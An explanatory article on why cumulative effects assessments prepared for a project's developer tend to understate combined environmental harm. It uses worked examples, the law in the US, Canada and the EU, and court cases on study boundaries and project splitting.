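# Why assessments written by a project's own developer understate cumulative harm

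## What is a cumulative effects assessment, and who writes it?

An environmental impact assessment is a study of what a proposed project, such as a mine or a dam, would probably do to its surroundings. A public authority reads it before deciding whether to approve the project. The company or public body that wants to build the project is called the proponent, and in many countries it prepares the study or pays for it.

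A cumulative effects assessment starts with something a project could affect, such as the fish downstream of a proposed mine. The assessor estimates what the mine would do to the fish in combination with every other past, present and future activity that affects them. An ordinary assessment deals mostly with the effects of the project alone, such as how much forest the mine would clear and what its waste water would do to the fish. A cumulative effects assessment can be a chapter of the impact assessment or a separate study. The *Cumulative Effects Assessment Practitioners Guide* (Hegmann, Cocklin and colleagues, 1999), a manual sponsored by the Canadian government, describes it as simply an impact assessment "done well".

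Governments ask for such studies because much environmental damage has no single cause. In *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act*, the Council on Environmental Quality (1997), the White House office for environmental policy, wrote that federal decisions had improved but the environment kept changing in unwanted ways, largely because of small increments. It gave the example of San Francisco Bay, where the decisions of more than 400 federal, state and local agencies may affect a single mile of the delta. Critics have argued since the 1990s that these studies work poorly because an assessment written for one project tends to find that the project adds little, even where the total harm is large.

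### What the law asks for

The best-known definition comes from regulations that the Council issued in 1978 to implement the National Environmental Policy Act, the main US law on environmental review. Under those regulations, a cumulative impact is the incremental impact of a proposed action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever undertakes them. Such impacts can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions" over a period of time. Because the definition covered actions by anyone, a forest agency weighing a timber permit had to count private logging in the same watershed too. "Reasonably foreseeable" is the legal test for which future projects an assessor must include.

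The definition is no longer in force. A 2020 rewrite of the regulations explicitly repealed it (GovInfo, 2021). The Council later restored cumulative impacts, then revoked all its regulations in February 2025 and made the revocation final in January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. Individual agencies still had their own rules, but these are changing too. The Department of the Interior dropped its requirement for cumulative impact analysis in February 2026, as the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law reported in *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026).

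Canada's duty dates from the *Canadian Environmental Assessment Act* (1992), which came into force in 1995. Every assessment under the Act had to consider the project's probable cumulative effects alongside other undertakings "that have been or will be carried out". Taken literally, "will be" is a stricter test for future projects than "reasonably foreseeable". The federal agency in charge at first advised assessors to count only projects that were approved or awaiting approval. It extended this advice to reasonably foreseeable projects in *Addressing Cumulative Environmental Effects under the Canadian Environmental Assessment Act* (1999), and left hypothetical ones to assessors' discretion. Parliament has since replaced the Act twice. *The Scope and Focus of Cumulative Effects and Regional Assessment*, a chapter on the current Impact Assessment Act, compares that Act's provisions on cumulative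 effects with good practice.

### Who writes the document

Canada's 1992 Act put the duty to assess on the "responsible authority", meaning the federal body whose permission the project needed. The authority could delegate any part of the study to anyone, but it had to make the decision itself. The proponent normally writes the document, usually through consultants. The Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency (2018) explained in *Assessing Cumulative Environmental Effects under the Canadian Environmental Assessment Act, 2012* that, for large projects, it issues project-specific guidelines and the proponent prepares an environmental impact statement that has to satisfy them. Similarly, a developer in the United Kingdom whose project needs an assessment submits an environmental statement with the application.

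In the United States, a federal agency is responsible for the document. Under the 1978 regulations, the agency wrote the full environmental impact statement itself or chose a contractor to do so, and the contractor had to declare that it had no financial interest in the outcome. Applicants could write only the shorter "environmental assessment", and the agency still had to evaluate the issues itself.

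Congress loosened this in 2023. The amended statute, reproduced in the legal database PolicyRisk, requires agencies to let a project's sponsor prepare either kind of document under agency supervision. The agency must then evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for its contents. A sponsor can also choose to pay the government a fee, in which case an environmental assessment must be finished within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Project Sponsor Opt-in Fees for Environmental Reviews*. The American system therefore now differs less in who drafts the text than in who is responsible for it. Whether the author's identity changes the findings is a disputed empirical question.

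### The steps, for an invented mine

Suppose a company wants to dig a copper mine in the southern part of a caribou herd's 5,000-square-kilometre range. The mine is invented, but the herd, its range and some of its problems come from an example in the Canadian agency's 2018 guidance.

The company's consultants begin with the valued components, the things whose condition the assessment will track. Government agencies, scientists, Indigenous groups and the public can all say what they value, and the agency gives direction in its guidelines, but the consultants have considerable freedom in defining each component and choosing how to measure it. Those choices can affect whether the assessment finds a problem. The Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency gives the example of a bird whose numbers are falling because the population is losing habitat in another country, even though its local habitat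 looks healthy. An assessor who measured local habitat instead of counting birds would miss the decline.

The study considers cumulative effects on the caribou only if the consultants predict a residual effect on them, meaning any effect, significant or not, that remains after mitigation. Whether cumulative effects are assessed therefore depends on a prediction in the company's own study.

Following the agency's direction, the company then proposes and justifies the study boundaries, which are the area and period the assessment will cover. The agency generally recommends an area that fits the valued component, here the whole range of the herd, and a period long enough to include effects that appear late. The company pays for the data, and a bigger area requires more. Hegmann and colleagues accepted that the limits of existing data may influence the boundary, since the cost of collecting more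 "may be prohibitive to the proponent".

The consultants then describe the baseline, the condition from which they will measure change. In Canadian guidance, this is the present-day condition, before the project starts, and an account of how the herd reached it. The company again pays for the aerial surveys and habitat maps.

Listing the other activities is harder, because the information belongs to other people. This range has roads and seismic lines, strips that oil and gas companies cut through the forest to survey the rock. Someone has proposed an airport just outside the range, close enough for the noise to carry into it. A rival company has announced a second mine. Our company's consultants choose what goes on the list, within the agency's rules, and work from public records. If the rival keeps its designs confidential, they have to make assumptions about its mine and state them. The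 work grows as a region develops, because each new project has more neighbours to describe than the one before.

The consultants then estimate the combined effect. A common method is to map every disturbance over the habitat and draw a buffer around each one, in which animals become scarcer. Suppose caribou avoid the land within 3 kilometres of the mine, which is about 28 square kilometres, or 0.6 per cent of the range. Suppose also that existing roads and seismic lines have already taken 1,600 square kilometres (32 per cent) from the herd, and that the airport and the second mine would take 370 more (7.4 per cent). The total is then 40 per cent. The 0.6 per cent is the mine's increment, the change in harm that the assessor attributes to this one project. Hegmann and colleagues wanted both the increment and the total in the document. The estimate is harder to make when effects interact and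 do more damage together than their sum.

The company proposes mitigation measures and pays for those on its own site. It might halt blasting in the calving season or replant its access road when the mine closes. But other companies cut the seismic lines, and the Canadian manual describes it as generally unreasonable to expect one proponent to bear the burden of mitigating what others have done. The manual relies on government agencies to start regional programmes.

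Last, the consultants judge whether the effect is significant, meaning serious enough to matter to the decision. Ideally they compare the total effect with a threshold, a level of stress beyond which the herd changes sharply or a rule is broken. For this herd, the threshold might be disturbance of 35 per cent of its range, beyond which biologists expect it to decline. For many real species nobody has established a threshold, so consultants rely on professional judgement. They usually judge the effect that would remain after mitigation, assuming the mitigation works. Fewer judge the effect before mitigation, which would show the decision-maker what happens if the mitigation fails.

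The proponent's consultants state whether they consider the project's likely harm significant, and the regulator then reaches its own conclusion. Under section 20 of Canada's 1992 Act, which governed the simpler reviews, the authority's decision depended largely on that question. It could permit the project if significant harm was unlikely, and had to refuse if significant harm was likely and nothing could justify it. Uncertain cases, and those where the benefits might justify the harm, went to the environment minister, who would refer them to a mediator or a review panel. The proponent therefore had good reason to want its consultants to find the harm "not significant".

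### Three separate failures

Suppose the company's assessment reports an increment of 0.6 per cent and a total of 40 per cent, and the regulator approves the mine. If someone later complains that the assessment understated cumulative harm, they could mean any of three things, and people often don't distinguish between them.

The increment could have been too low. If caribou keep 8 kilometres away from the mine, they lose about 200 square kilometres, or 4 per cent of the range, which is seven times the reported figure. The total would then be too low as well, but only by a few percentage points.

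Understating cumulative harm could mean reporting a total that is too low. Suppose the consultants assessed the mine correctly but left out the airport and the second mine. The total they report drops from 40 per cent to about 33, below the 35 per cent at which the herd starts to decline, so the regulator does not learn that the actual total would exceed that limit.

Both numbers could also be right, and the regulator could approve the mine because 0.6 per cent is small. The assessment of Eagle Terrace, a housing subdivision proposed for a mountain valley in Alberta, shows how easily this can happen. Its assessors calculated the loss of habitat for a songbird, Swainson's thrush. Existing development had removed 38 per cent of the moderate-quality habitat, foreseeable projects would remove another 7.2 per cent, and the subdivision would remove 0.1 per cent. Measured against the land still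 undisturbed at each stage, the figures rose to 47, 17 and 0.2 per cent. Hegmann and colleagues, who recount the case, note that practitioners usually treat a change of under 1 per cent as insignificant and one of over 10 per cent as significant. By that convention, the subdivision's effect is insignificant on either calculation, even though the loss from existing development alone is significant on both.

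This last case may not be an error, since refusing the subdivision would have saved the thrush very little habitat. But the system fails if every proponent in the valley can win approval with the same argument.

These failures have to be detected in different ways. Monitoring around a working mine can show that the estimate of its increment was too low, but only a survey of the whole range can show that the total was too low. The habit of excusing small shares is a way of interpreting correct numbers, so neither kind of fieldwork would expose it and better data would not change it. Each suspected cause therefore has to be matched to the failures it produces, whether it is a badly drawn study boundary, a damaged baseline, missing future projects, a lack of authority over other companies or payment by the applicant.

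## How can every project's contribution be small when the total harm is large?

Part of the gap between small increments and a large total would remain even if every developer measured its own harm perfectly and reported it honestly. An increment is the difference between two conditions, and there are several reasonable pairs to compare. A regulator who tests each increment against a fixed limit also doesn't limit the number of increments.

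In the simplest case, the harms add up. The invented copper mine would take 0.6 per cent of the caribou's range, small enough to be judged insignificant. If nothing else disturbed the range, and the mines stood far enough apart that their zones did not overlap, about sixty of them could open before disturbance reached the herd's threshold of 35 per cent. The developer of the mine that pushed the range past that threshold would report the same 0.6 per cent as the developer of the first.

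The combined harm from several projects often differs from the sum of their separate harms. The Council on Environmental Quality gives the example of one project that would kill 25 per cent of a trout population and another that would kill 10 per cent. Together they might kill 35 per cent, or fewer, or more. The toll would be lower if the second project killed a tenth of the 75 per cent that survived the first, for a total of 32.5 per cent. It could exceed 35 per cent if the first project weakened the survivors. Effects can also reinforce each other, as in the Council's example of a river that receives both nutrients and heated water. The two cause an algal bloom, and the water loses more oxygen than the sum of the separate losses.

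### Three measures of one project's increment

Let x be the total stress on a valued component, such as the share of a river's water that people take out, and let D(x) be the harm which that stress causes. (Putting every stress on one scale is a simplification, since heat and nutrients are different things, but the problem already appears in the simple version.) A new project adds an amount of stress s. Its increment could mean any of the following:

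- **Alone:** D(s) − D(0), the harm the project would do if nothing else affected the component.
- **In sequence:** D(P + s) − D(P), where P is the stress already present when the project arrives.
- **Last-in:** D(X) − D(X − s), where X is the final total from all projects, including later ones. This is the harm that would disappear if this one project dropped out and all the others went ahead.

When harm is proportional to stress, all of these give the same answer. When it isn't, they can differ enormously.

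Suppose a total stress of x on a river causes harm D(x) = x², so that doubling the stress quadruples the harm. If ten projects each add a stress of 1, the total stress is 10 and the total harm is 100. Measured alone, each project does a harm of 1, so the ten separate figures add up to only 10. The other 90 units of harm result from the projects sharing the river, and no project's figure includes them.

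In sequence, the first project adds 1² − 0² = 1, the second adds 2² − 1² = 3, the third adds 5, and so on up to 10² − 9² = 19 for the tenth. These increments sum to the total of 100. They would sum to the total for a curve of any shape, because each project starts where the previous one ended. But each project's increment depends on the order of arrival, so the tenth's is 19 times the first's even if the two projects are identical.

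A project's last-in increment is the harm that would be avoided if only that project were missing. It is 10² − 9² = 19 for each of the ten projects, regardless of the order in which they were built. The ten increments sum to 190, nearly twice the actual harm of 100.

Some harm saturates, meaning that it reaches its maximum early and more stress makes it no worse. The Council lists the blocking of fish passage by multiple dams as a typical cumulative problem for the agency that licenses hydropower. Suppose a river has ten dams, none of which salmon can pass, and all the spawning grounds lie above the highest dam. If losing the salmon run counts as a harm of 100, any dam alone would cause all of it. In sequence, the first dam causes 100 and the other nine cause nothing. Last-in, every dam scores zero, because the other nine would still block the river if it were removed. Each owner could therefore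 correctly show that removing their own dam would not bring back any salmon. Philosophers call such harm overdetermined, and it comes up again where several AI models could each enable the same attack.

| Sum of ten increments | Proportional harm, D(x) = 10x | Accelerating harm, D(x) = x² | Saturating harm (ten dams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| In sequence | 100 | 100 | 100 |
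| Last-in | 100 | 190 | 0 |
| Actual total | 100 | 100 | 100 |

So an assessor can understate a project's part in the harm even if every measurement is correct. Measuring the harm the project would do alone understates its part when harm accelerates as projects accumulate, while measuring the harm it adds after all the others understates its part when harm levels off.

Which measure an assessment uses depends on what it assumes about other projects. According to Duinker and Greig, in *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada*, a project's impact should be measured as the difference between a future with the project and a future without it. If both futures include everything else that will eventually be built, this is the last-in measure. If they include only what already stands, it is the in-sequence measure. The 1978 American definition fell between the two because it counted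 reasonably foreseeable future actions. But Duinker and Greig observed that most Canadian assessments of the time analysed the project in the usual way, then added a token chapter on cumulative effects. To the extent that the main analysis ignored other stresses, it was closer to the alone measure.

The choice of measure matters less in some fields than in others. Climate researchers face the same difficulty when they divide responsibility for warming among countries, because warming does not rise in strict proportion to emissions. Trudinger and Enting (2005), in *Comparison of formalisms for attributing responsibility for climate change*, tried several formal methods and found that the results typically differed by no more than a few per cent. For warming in the year 2000, the spread from the choice of method was only about a fifth of the spread from other choices, such as which climate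 model to use. The harm to a salmon run behind ten dams is much further from proportional. An assessor therefore needs some idea of how total harm rises as projects are added before deciding whether the choice of measure matters much.

### What a limit on each increment allows

Suppose a regulator calls an increment significant if it exceeds 20, and approves everything below that. With D(x) = x², all ten projects pass on any of the measures because the largest figure anyone reports is 19, even though the total harm is 100.

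On the in-sequence measure, this regulator eventually refuses a project, because an eleventh would add 21, but by then the harm is already five times the limit. The level of harm at which approvals stop also depends on the size of the projects. If each project were half the size, forty would pass and the harm would reach 400. At a tenth of the size, a thousand would pass and the harm would reach 10,000. Under the same rule, many small companies can therefore do far more approved damage to a valley than a few large ones, even if every company is honest and every assessment is exact.

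When each project is measured alone, it scores 1 however many came before it, so approvals never stop. They also never stop when harm is proportional. Under an in-sequence test, the first dam on a river would be refused, but if the river already has a dam, every later one scores zero and is approved.

Dividing the harm more fairly would not help. One could average each project's in-sequence increment over every possible order of arrival, which gives what economists call the Shapley value. In both the accelerating case and the case of the dams, each project's share is 10. The shares sum to the correct total of 100 and no project gains from arriving early, but all ten still pass a limit of 20.

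American courts have worried about people exploiting this on purpose. A Ninth Circuit opinion published by FindLaw draws on *Kern v. Bureau of Land Management* (2002) to explain that agencies must look at cumulative impacts because they could otherwise avoid a full review by taking many small actions, each insignificant, that together do substantial harm. The half-size projects above show how much someone could gain by splitting a project. They also show that the same problem arises without anyone intending it in a region where most projects are naturally small.

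A large total harm is not in itself a mistake, since the benefits may be larger. In-sequence increments sum to the total harm, so if each project's benefits outweigh its own increment, the benefits of all the projects together outweigh all the harm. A society might accept 100 units of harm from the ten projects in return for 150 units of benefit. The mistake is to leave the harm out of that comparison. A regulator who weighs the tenth project's 19 units of harm against its benefits takes the harm into account, but one who labels the 19 units "insignificant" and moves on has counted them as zero, and has done the same with the nine increments before them. Weighing totals this way also assumes that enough benefit can make up for any harm, and people don't usually think that about the disappearance of a caribou herd.

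The direct remedy is to limit total harm. If the regulator in the example refused any project that would take total harm above 100, ten projects of size 1 could go ahead, or twenty of half the size, and splitting a project would gain nothing. Duinker and Greig want this kind of test. They think conserving a valued component depends on keeping the combined effect of all stresses on it within tolerable levels. Somebody would then have to decide who gets to use what remains of the limit.

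### Two projects on one stream

Duinker and Greig give an example of how a project can have no effect by itself and still contribute to a disaster. Suppose that fish in a stream come to no detectable harm as long as 30 per cent of the flow remains when the water is low, so people can remove up to 70 per cent. One project would draw out 40 per cent of the flow and another 35 per cent. Neither would affect the fish by itself, but together they would take 75 per cent, with devastating results.

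Each project here causes no harm when assessed alone. When the projects are assessed in sequence, the first causes no harm and the second causes all of it. When each is assessed as if it were added last, each is responsible for the whole loss, because the fish would be safe if either project withdrew.

Duinker and Greig's example shows that a project with no significant effect by itself can still have a significant cumulative effect. They call the opposite argument attractive, but it would wrongly let an assessor stop after finding that the project alone has no significant effect. Their article is based on career experience, not a formal review of assessments, so it provides limited evidence of how often assessors go wrong. That doesn't weaken the example, because one counterexample is enough to disprove a general rule.

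The Canadian test requires a study of cumulative effects even when a project's residual effect is insignificant, so it would catch many cases that this rule of thumb misses. It would still miss this one if the valued component is the fish. They show no effect when the flow falls by 40 per cent, so the first company's consultants have no residual effect to include in a cumulative study. If the consultants had chosen the river's flow instead, they would have reported a 40 per cent reduction and gone on to ask who else was taking water.

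If the companies in this example apply one after the other, a proper assessment of the second project should catch the problem. The second company's consultants should notice that 40 per cent of the water is already taken, add their own 35, and report that the fish will not survive. The regulator can then refuse the second application or limit that company to 30 per cent. But by then it is too late to ask the first company to manage with less, which would have left room for both. And if the two companies apply at about the same time and neither knows the other's plans, both assessments can report that the fish will survive.

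The regulator also has to know that the limit is 70 per cent, and such thresholds are difficult and sometimes impossible to determine. Fish in a real river face other threats besides water withdrawals. Duinker and Greig describe a power plant that would trap fish at its water intake and warm the river at its outflow. The same fish already live with pollution from upstream and crowds of anglers every weekend. Duinker and Greig write that it is "patently wrong" to assume that one can analyse each of these threats separately and add up the results.

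### The tyranny of small decisions

The general idea is older than cumulative effects assessment and comes from economics. *A Closed Road* (Futility Closet, 2016) describes a passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York, in the 1950s. It was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or air when they could. The railway lost too much revenue to continue and closed the line in May 1959, to the travellers' dismay.

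Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, used the case in his 1966 article *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*. Each time they travelled, people chose only how to make that trip, and no single fare would have decided whether the trains kept running, but the railway based its decision on the sum of those choices. In a passage that Futility Closet quotes, Kahn supposes that a hundred consumers each choose x, and that the market responds with a decision X equal to 100x. Those consumers would not necessarily have voted for X if asked. Kahn wrote that the consumer can be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts in which he exercises ...".

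Kahn also proposed a test, which was to ask each resident how much they would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. If the pledges come to more than the residents were actually paying in fares, the closure was to that extent a market failure. This claim is narrower than the slogan suggests, because small decisions do not always add up to a bad result. If the pledges had fallen short, closing the line would have been the right decision.

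*Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982) applied Kahn's idea to nature. Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland. Landowners and officials converted hundreds of small tracts, one at a time, and nobody ever decided whether the coast should lose half its marshes. If there had been 300 conversions of equal size, each would have removed about a sixth of 1 per cent of the original marsh.

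Odum described the Florida Everglades in the same way. People chose to add one more drainage canal, one more road, one more retirement village and one more well for Miami's drinking water. Together these decisions reduced the flow of water into the national park, worsened its droughts and encouraged unnaturally hot fires, although nobody had chosen those results.

Odum's short essay argues by example. He supposes that the public would probably have preferred to keep the marshes but cites no survey, so he never applies anything like Kahn's test. The marsh losses also came almost entirely before 1970, when the National Environmental Policy Act took effect. They are good evidence that small decisions can add up to large damage, but not that formal assessments fail to prevent it, because hardly anyone was writing them yet.

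According to the Council on Environmental Quality, federal agencies in a typical year in the 1990s prepared about 45,000 short reviews, known as environmental assessments, and only 450 full impact statements. A short review mainly establishes whether a project's effects are significant, which means testing one increment against a limit. The Council thought that such reviews tended to underestimate cumulative effects for this reason. It cited a study by McCold and Holman of 89 short reviews that agencies had announced in the first half of 1992. Only 35 of them mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions. The choice between measures therefore did not arise in most of the sample.

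The Blueberry River First Nation, an Indigenous community in northeastern British Columbia, complained about the combined effects of industrial development that the province had authorised across its territory. Olszynski reports in *Counting Straws* that the province's Supreme Court agreed in 2021 that this development had significantly diminished the community's ability to exercise its treaty rights to hunt, fish and trap there.

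## How does the choice of study area and time period shrink the result?

The consultants calculated that the invented copper mine took 0.6 per cent of the caribou's range by dividing the land it removed by the whole range. Dividing by a different area would have changed the percentage but not the effect on the herd. A study area that is too large dilutes the loss with land the herd never uses, and one that is too small leaves out other companies' projects. The choice of time period can cause similar errors.

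### One herd, three study areas

Suppose a smaller herd has a range of 50,000 hectares, and five companies each clear 2,000 hectares of it. One project takes 4 per cent of the range, and all five take 20 per cent. One company's consultants could instead choose a study area of 1,000,000 hectares, or one of 10,000 hectares around their own site.

| Study area | Loss from one project | Loss from all projects inside the area |
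|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hectares around one site | 20% | 20% (one project) |
| The herd's range, 50,000 hectares | 4% | 20% (five projects) |
| A region of 1,000,000 hectares | 0.2% | 1% (five projects) |

Measured against the herd's range, the five projects together are well above the usual 10 per cent mark for a significant change, but measured against the region they only just reach the 1 per cent mark for an insignificant one. Each project alone is far below 1 per cent of the region. Even if the companies cleared the herd's entire range, the regional figure would be only 5 per cent. A regulator who receives only the regional percentage cannot apply a threshold such as 35 per cent of the range.

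A small study area lets the consultants call the effect local, even though it raises the share of land cleared from 4 per cent to 20 per cent. They can point out that the herd has another 48,000 hectares, but it actually has 40,000, because four other companies are clearing land outside the study area. The consultants' estimate of the project's own clearing is correct, but their total for all clearing is too low.

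A tightly drawn boundary can also exaggerate the loss. If the five clearings lie close together, an opponent could draw the boundary around 12,500 hectares and report a loss of 80 per cent. But the proponent usually proposes the boundary and has no reason to exaggerate the harm. Reporting the loss in hectares as well is one safeguard. The five companies clear 10,000 hectares wherever anyone draws the boundary, and a reader who knows the size of the range can recalculate the percentage.

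Ireland once used the size of the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare with unusual plants and many archaeological remains, as a defence in court. A 1996 report found 59 sites where people had recently turned such land into pasture, 256 hectares in all. When the European Commission took Ireland to court over this and other matters, Ireland answered that about 250 hectares, roughly 0.8 per cent, was not significant in an area of about 30,000. Using a percentage of land area assumes that every hectare is equally valuable, which was plainly untrue in the Burren. Of the 59 sites, 31 were in areas proposed for protection, and the report recorded the loss of holy wells and ancient field systems. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999) concluded that the clearances, considered together, were likely to have significant effects.

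### How long the study looks ahead

Suppose the five projects are mines that each operate for 20 years, and each opens when the one before it closes. After a mine closes, the forest needs another 60 years to become caribou habitat again, so each mine keeps its 2,000 hectares out of use for 80 years. From year 60 to year 100, four of the five sites are out of use at once, which is 16 per cent of the range. If the forest never recovers, the loss reaches 20 per cent when the fifth mine opens and remains at that level.

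An assessor who counts each mine only while it operates will never count more than one mine at a time, or a loss of more than 4 per cent. The consultants for the later mines may well notice the old clearings, but they can treat these as part of the existing landscape, which is the damaged baseline problem.

Short study periods also miss effects that appear late. If a mine closes after 20 years and its waste rock starts to leak acid in year 25, a study that ends at closure will miss it. The Council on Environmental Quality lists acid mine drainage, radioactive contamination and the extinction of species as damage that can far outlast the activity that caused it.

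Averaging harm over a long period can understate it, just as averaging over a large area can. If blasting keeps caribou away from their calving ground for two springs, that is only 5 per cent of the springs in a 40-year project. The disturbance would look minor when averaged over the project's life, even if the herd lost most of its calves in both years.

Hegmann and colleagues give assessors three options for the end of the assessment period: when the project stops operating, after the company has closed and restored the site, or when the valued component has recovered. They say that each later option better reflects the true effects, but that effects become harder to quantify beyond about 30 to 50 years. They add that, in practice, assessments often limit the past to the year in which the consultants collected their data and the future to projects that are certain to go ahead.

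The Council's advice on time is looser. It suggests that if a project's effects are expected to last five years, five years may be the right period for the cumulative study. It adds that assessors may sometimes need to look further ahead, because studies of single projects usually stop once the project's own effects fall below a significant level. The remaining effects can still combine with those of other projects and become significant again.

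A proponent can also obtain approval for a limited period and ask for more time later. Belgium had limited its nuclear power stations to 40 years of operation, and in 2015 its parliament gave two of them about ten more. *Environmental impact assessment of projects* (2022), the European Commission's digest of court rulings, records that the EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that the extension and the renovation it required were a project that needed its own assessment. The court likened the scale of the environmental risk to that of first starting up the stations. According to ClientEarth's *Court of Justice confirms Habitats Directive screening applies to temporal extensions* (2020), the court took a similar view of construction permits, ruling that an authority that extends one must consider the obligation to screen for effects on protected habitats.

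### What the guidance asks for

The American and Canadian manuals both recommend using natural boundaries for a study where possible. The Council on Environmental Quality gives the example of the Anacostia River, whose basin crosses the borders of several local governments. A restoration plan for the river makes more sense if it covers the whole basin than if it covers only one of those territories.

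The Council also gives a procedure for choosing the study area. The analyst works out which area the project will affect, lists the resources there, and finds out how far each extends beyond it. The largest of the resulting areas is usually the right one for the cumulative study. This protects against leaving out other projects, but the area can be so large that it hides the harm. If one of the resources is a duck that breeds across half a continent, almost any marsh will look trivial by comparison.

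The manual also lets the analyst choose among many study areas. For water quality, the options include a stream, a watershed, a river basin and an estuary, "or parts thereof". For migratory animals, they include the breeding grounds, the migration route, the wintering areas and the total range of the affected population. An analyst could defend several of these for the same project and get very different percentages.

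In their manual, Hegmann and colleagues want boundaries for plants and animals to be "ecologically defensible", such as the edge of a herd's winter range. They prefer a separate boundary for each valued component, since air pollution and caribou don't cover the same area. They also advise setting the boundary where cumulative effects become insignificant. This is sensible but circular, because the consultants have to judge how far significant effects reach before doing the study needed to find out. Hegmann and colleagues accept that the first boundary is often an educated guess and ask assessors to move it if new information warrants it.

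Both manuals are advisory. The Council expressly denies that its handbook creates new requirements, and the Canadian authors offer theirs as guidance only.

The Canadian manual describes how assessors chose the study areas for three projects. For Eagle Terrace, the 60-hectare housing subdivision, they used the area covered by an existing vegetation map. It included many neighbouring developments, but the figure of 0.1 per cent for the thrush's habitat therefore depended partly on how much of the valley somebody had already mapped. For an oil sands project at Cold Lake in Alberta, the assessors confined the study of wildlife and vegetation to a township, partly because the available aerial photographs were limited, and judged this information sufficient. For the widening of a highway in Banff National Park, they used two regional areas. The smaller followed the mountain valleys, which constrain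 the movement of animals, and the larger partly followed administrative borders.

These three cases are the manual's chosen illustrations, so they don't establish how common such boundaries are. A broader study, *Cumulative effects assessment* (Therivel and Ross, 2007), examined assessments of individual projects in Canada and of broader plans in the United Kingdom, and concluded that both handled questions of scale poorly. Many of the assessors had no clear method, or no method at all, for deciding what to include, and paid little attention to past and likely future activities beyond the project or plan. Some tried to apportion "blame" for cumulative effects.

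Therivel and Ross relied on published literature and especially on cases they already knew. Their conclusion is therefore an expert judgement, not a measured rate, and it doesn't establish how far the boundaries changed the findings. A direct test would recalculate a set of finished assessments over the full range of the animal concerned and count how many findings of "not significant" still held. Therivel and Ross found the problem in British plans as well as Canadian projects. If assessors of broad plans also struggle with scale, the self-interest of a company seeking a permit cannot be the only cause.

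### Splitting one project into several

A developer can also choose the boundary of the project itself by dividing a large development into smaller parts, which lawyers call project splitting or "salami-slicing". Many countries require an assessment only for projects above a certain size, so splitting may avoid one altogether, whereas the half-size projects in the previous section were still assessed.

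The Irish case depended largely on such limits. Under the Irish rules, a developer who planted new forest needed an assessment only if the planted area exceeded 70 hectares. This total included any neighbouring land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years, which stopped the simplest way of splitting a project, but it excluded land planted by other applicants. Pettigo Plateau, an intact bog on the border with Northern Ireland, covers about 2,097 hectares. Thirty developers could have planted a bog of that size, at 69.9 hectares each, without any assessment.

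The limit for peat extraction was 50 hectares, ten times the limit for gravel. At least 49 companies were producing peat, and Ireland did not deny that no peat project had ever been assessed. At Clonfinane Bog, extraction began in 1994 on an area below the limit. By the time someone asked in 1996 whether the project needed an assessment, it covered more than 50 hectares.

Ireland argued that the Commission had not proved that anyone had abused the limits. The European Court of Justice replied that it did not need to, because the defect was in the wording of the rules. A government may set size limits, but not so high that practically every project of a given type escapes assessment, unless all those projects taken together are unlikely to have significant effects. This test covers both a developer who splits a project on purpose and unconnected landowners who each clear a few hectares.

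In the same case, the Commission also complained about intensive sheep farming, which it blamed for serious damage to 60,000 hectares in the west of Ireland. It lost on this point because it had not shown that grazing was a "project" under the law, so the largest area of damage in the case fell outside the duty to assess.

*Environmental impact assessment of projects* lists seven later rulings, up to 2022, that repeat the principle against splitting. One concerned the M30, a ring road in Madrid. According to the legal database InforMEA, the authorities had divided its reconstruction into 15 sub-projects and considered each one separately. The court held in 2008 that they could not avoid the law this way. By then the road was almost complete, as Transport & Environment's *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment* pointed out, so the ruling was more useful as a precedent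 than to the people who had brought the case.

Splitting a project across several permits can be lawful. In 2013 Global Petroleum applied for four permits to explore for oil and gas in neighbouring parts of the Adriatic Sea. Each covered slightly less than 750 square kilometres, the Italian maximum for one permit, according to the European Ombudsman's *(CJEU) Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-110/20*. Together they covered almost 3,000 square kilometres. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-110/20* (2022) allowed Italy to grant several such permits to one company, provided that it assessed their cumulative effect and gave other companies fair access.

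That condition may protect the environment less than treating the parts as one project. Local Government Lawyer's *When two become one* explains that, in Britain, an assessment of two developments' cumulative effects is generally narrower than an assessment of both as a single project. Two developments treated as one may also be large enough to need an assessment that neither would need alone. British courts therefore ask whether a development is an integral part of a larger project, according to the law firm Brodies' *Environmental impact assessment recent caselaw on the project and cumulative assessment*.

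Enríquez de Salamanca (2016), in *Project splitting in environmental impact assessment*, reviewed literature, law and practice, mainly from Spain, and found that splitting is much more common than generally accepted. Developers split projects in different ways and for different reasons, so a rule aimed only at developers trying to avoid assessment will miss some cases. Enríquez de Salamanca recommends replacing size limits with case-by-case examination. Ireland now uses both size limits and case-by-case examination, and its authorities make at least a preliminary examination of listed types of development that fall below the limits, according to a Department of Housing paper. In 2026 the government consulted on removing formal screening for most small housing and urban developments, according to *Environment and planning* by the law firm Arthur Cox.

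Regulators can also ask for the whole plan at the start. In 1993 Alberta's energy regulator told oil and gas companies in a sensitive part of the Rocky Mountain foothills to submit development plans instead of applying for one well at a time. Hegmann and colleagues note that the plans had to begin with the earliest exploration, when a company could not yet know how much it would build. The same uncertainty affects any project that proceeds in stages, including an AI developer's series of small model releases.

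### Somebody has to draw the line

Every study has to stop somewhere, so a boundary that excludes things is not evidence of bad faith. The Council on Environmental Quality warns that nobody can analyse a project's effects on the universe and that overly broad boundaries make a study unwieldy. It gives the example of a proposed power plant on a river where trout spawn below the site. The cumulative study should include an existing mine and planned logging, because both would affect the spawning area. It can leave out a nearby farming area, because sediment from there enters the river further downstream.

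Widening a study can also correctly make a project look small. Sinclair, Doelle and Duinker (2017), in *Looking Up, Down, and Sideways*, suggest that a study of everything affecting a fish species in Canada's Bay of Fundy might show that its future depends far more on fishing than on tidal turbines. The proponent would be right to report this. Such a study adds other causes of harm to the fish, whereas the million-hectare region only adds land that the caribou don't use.

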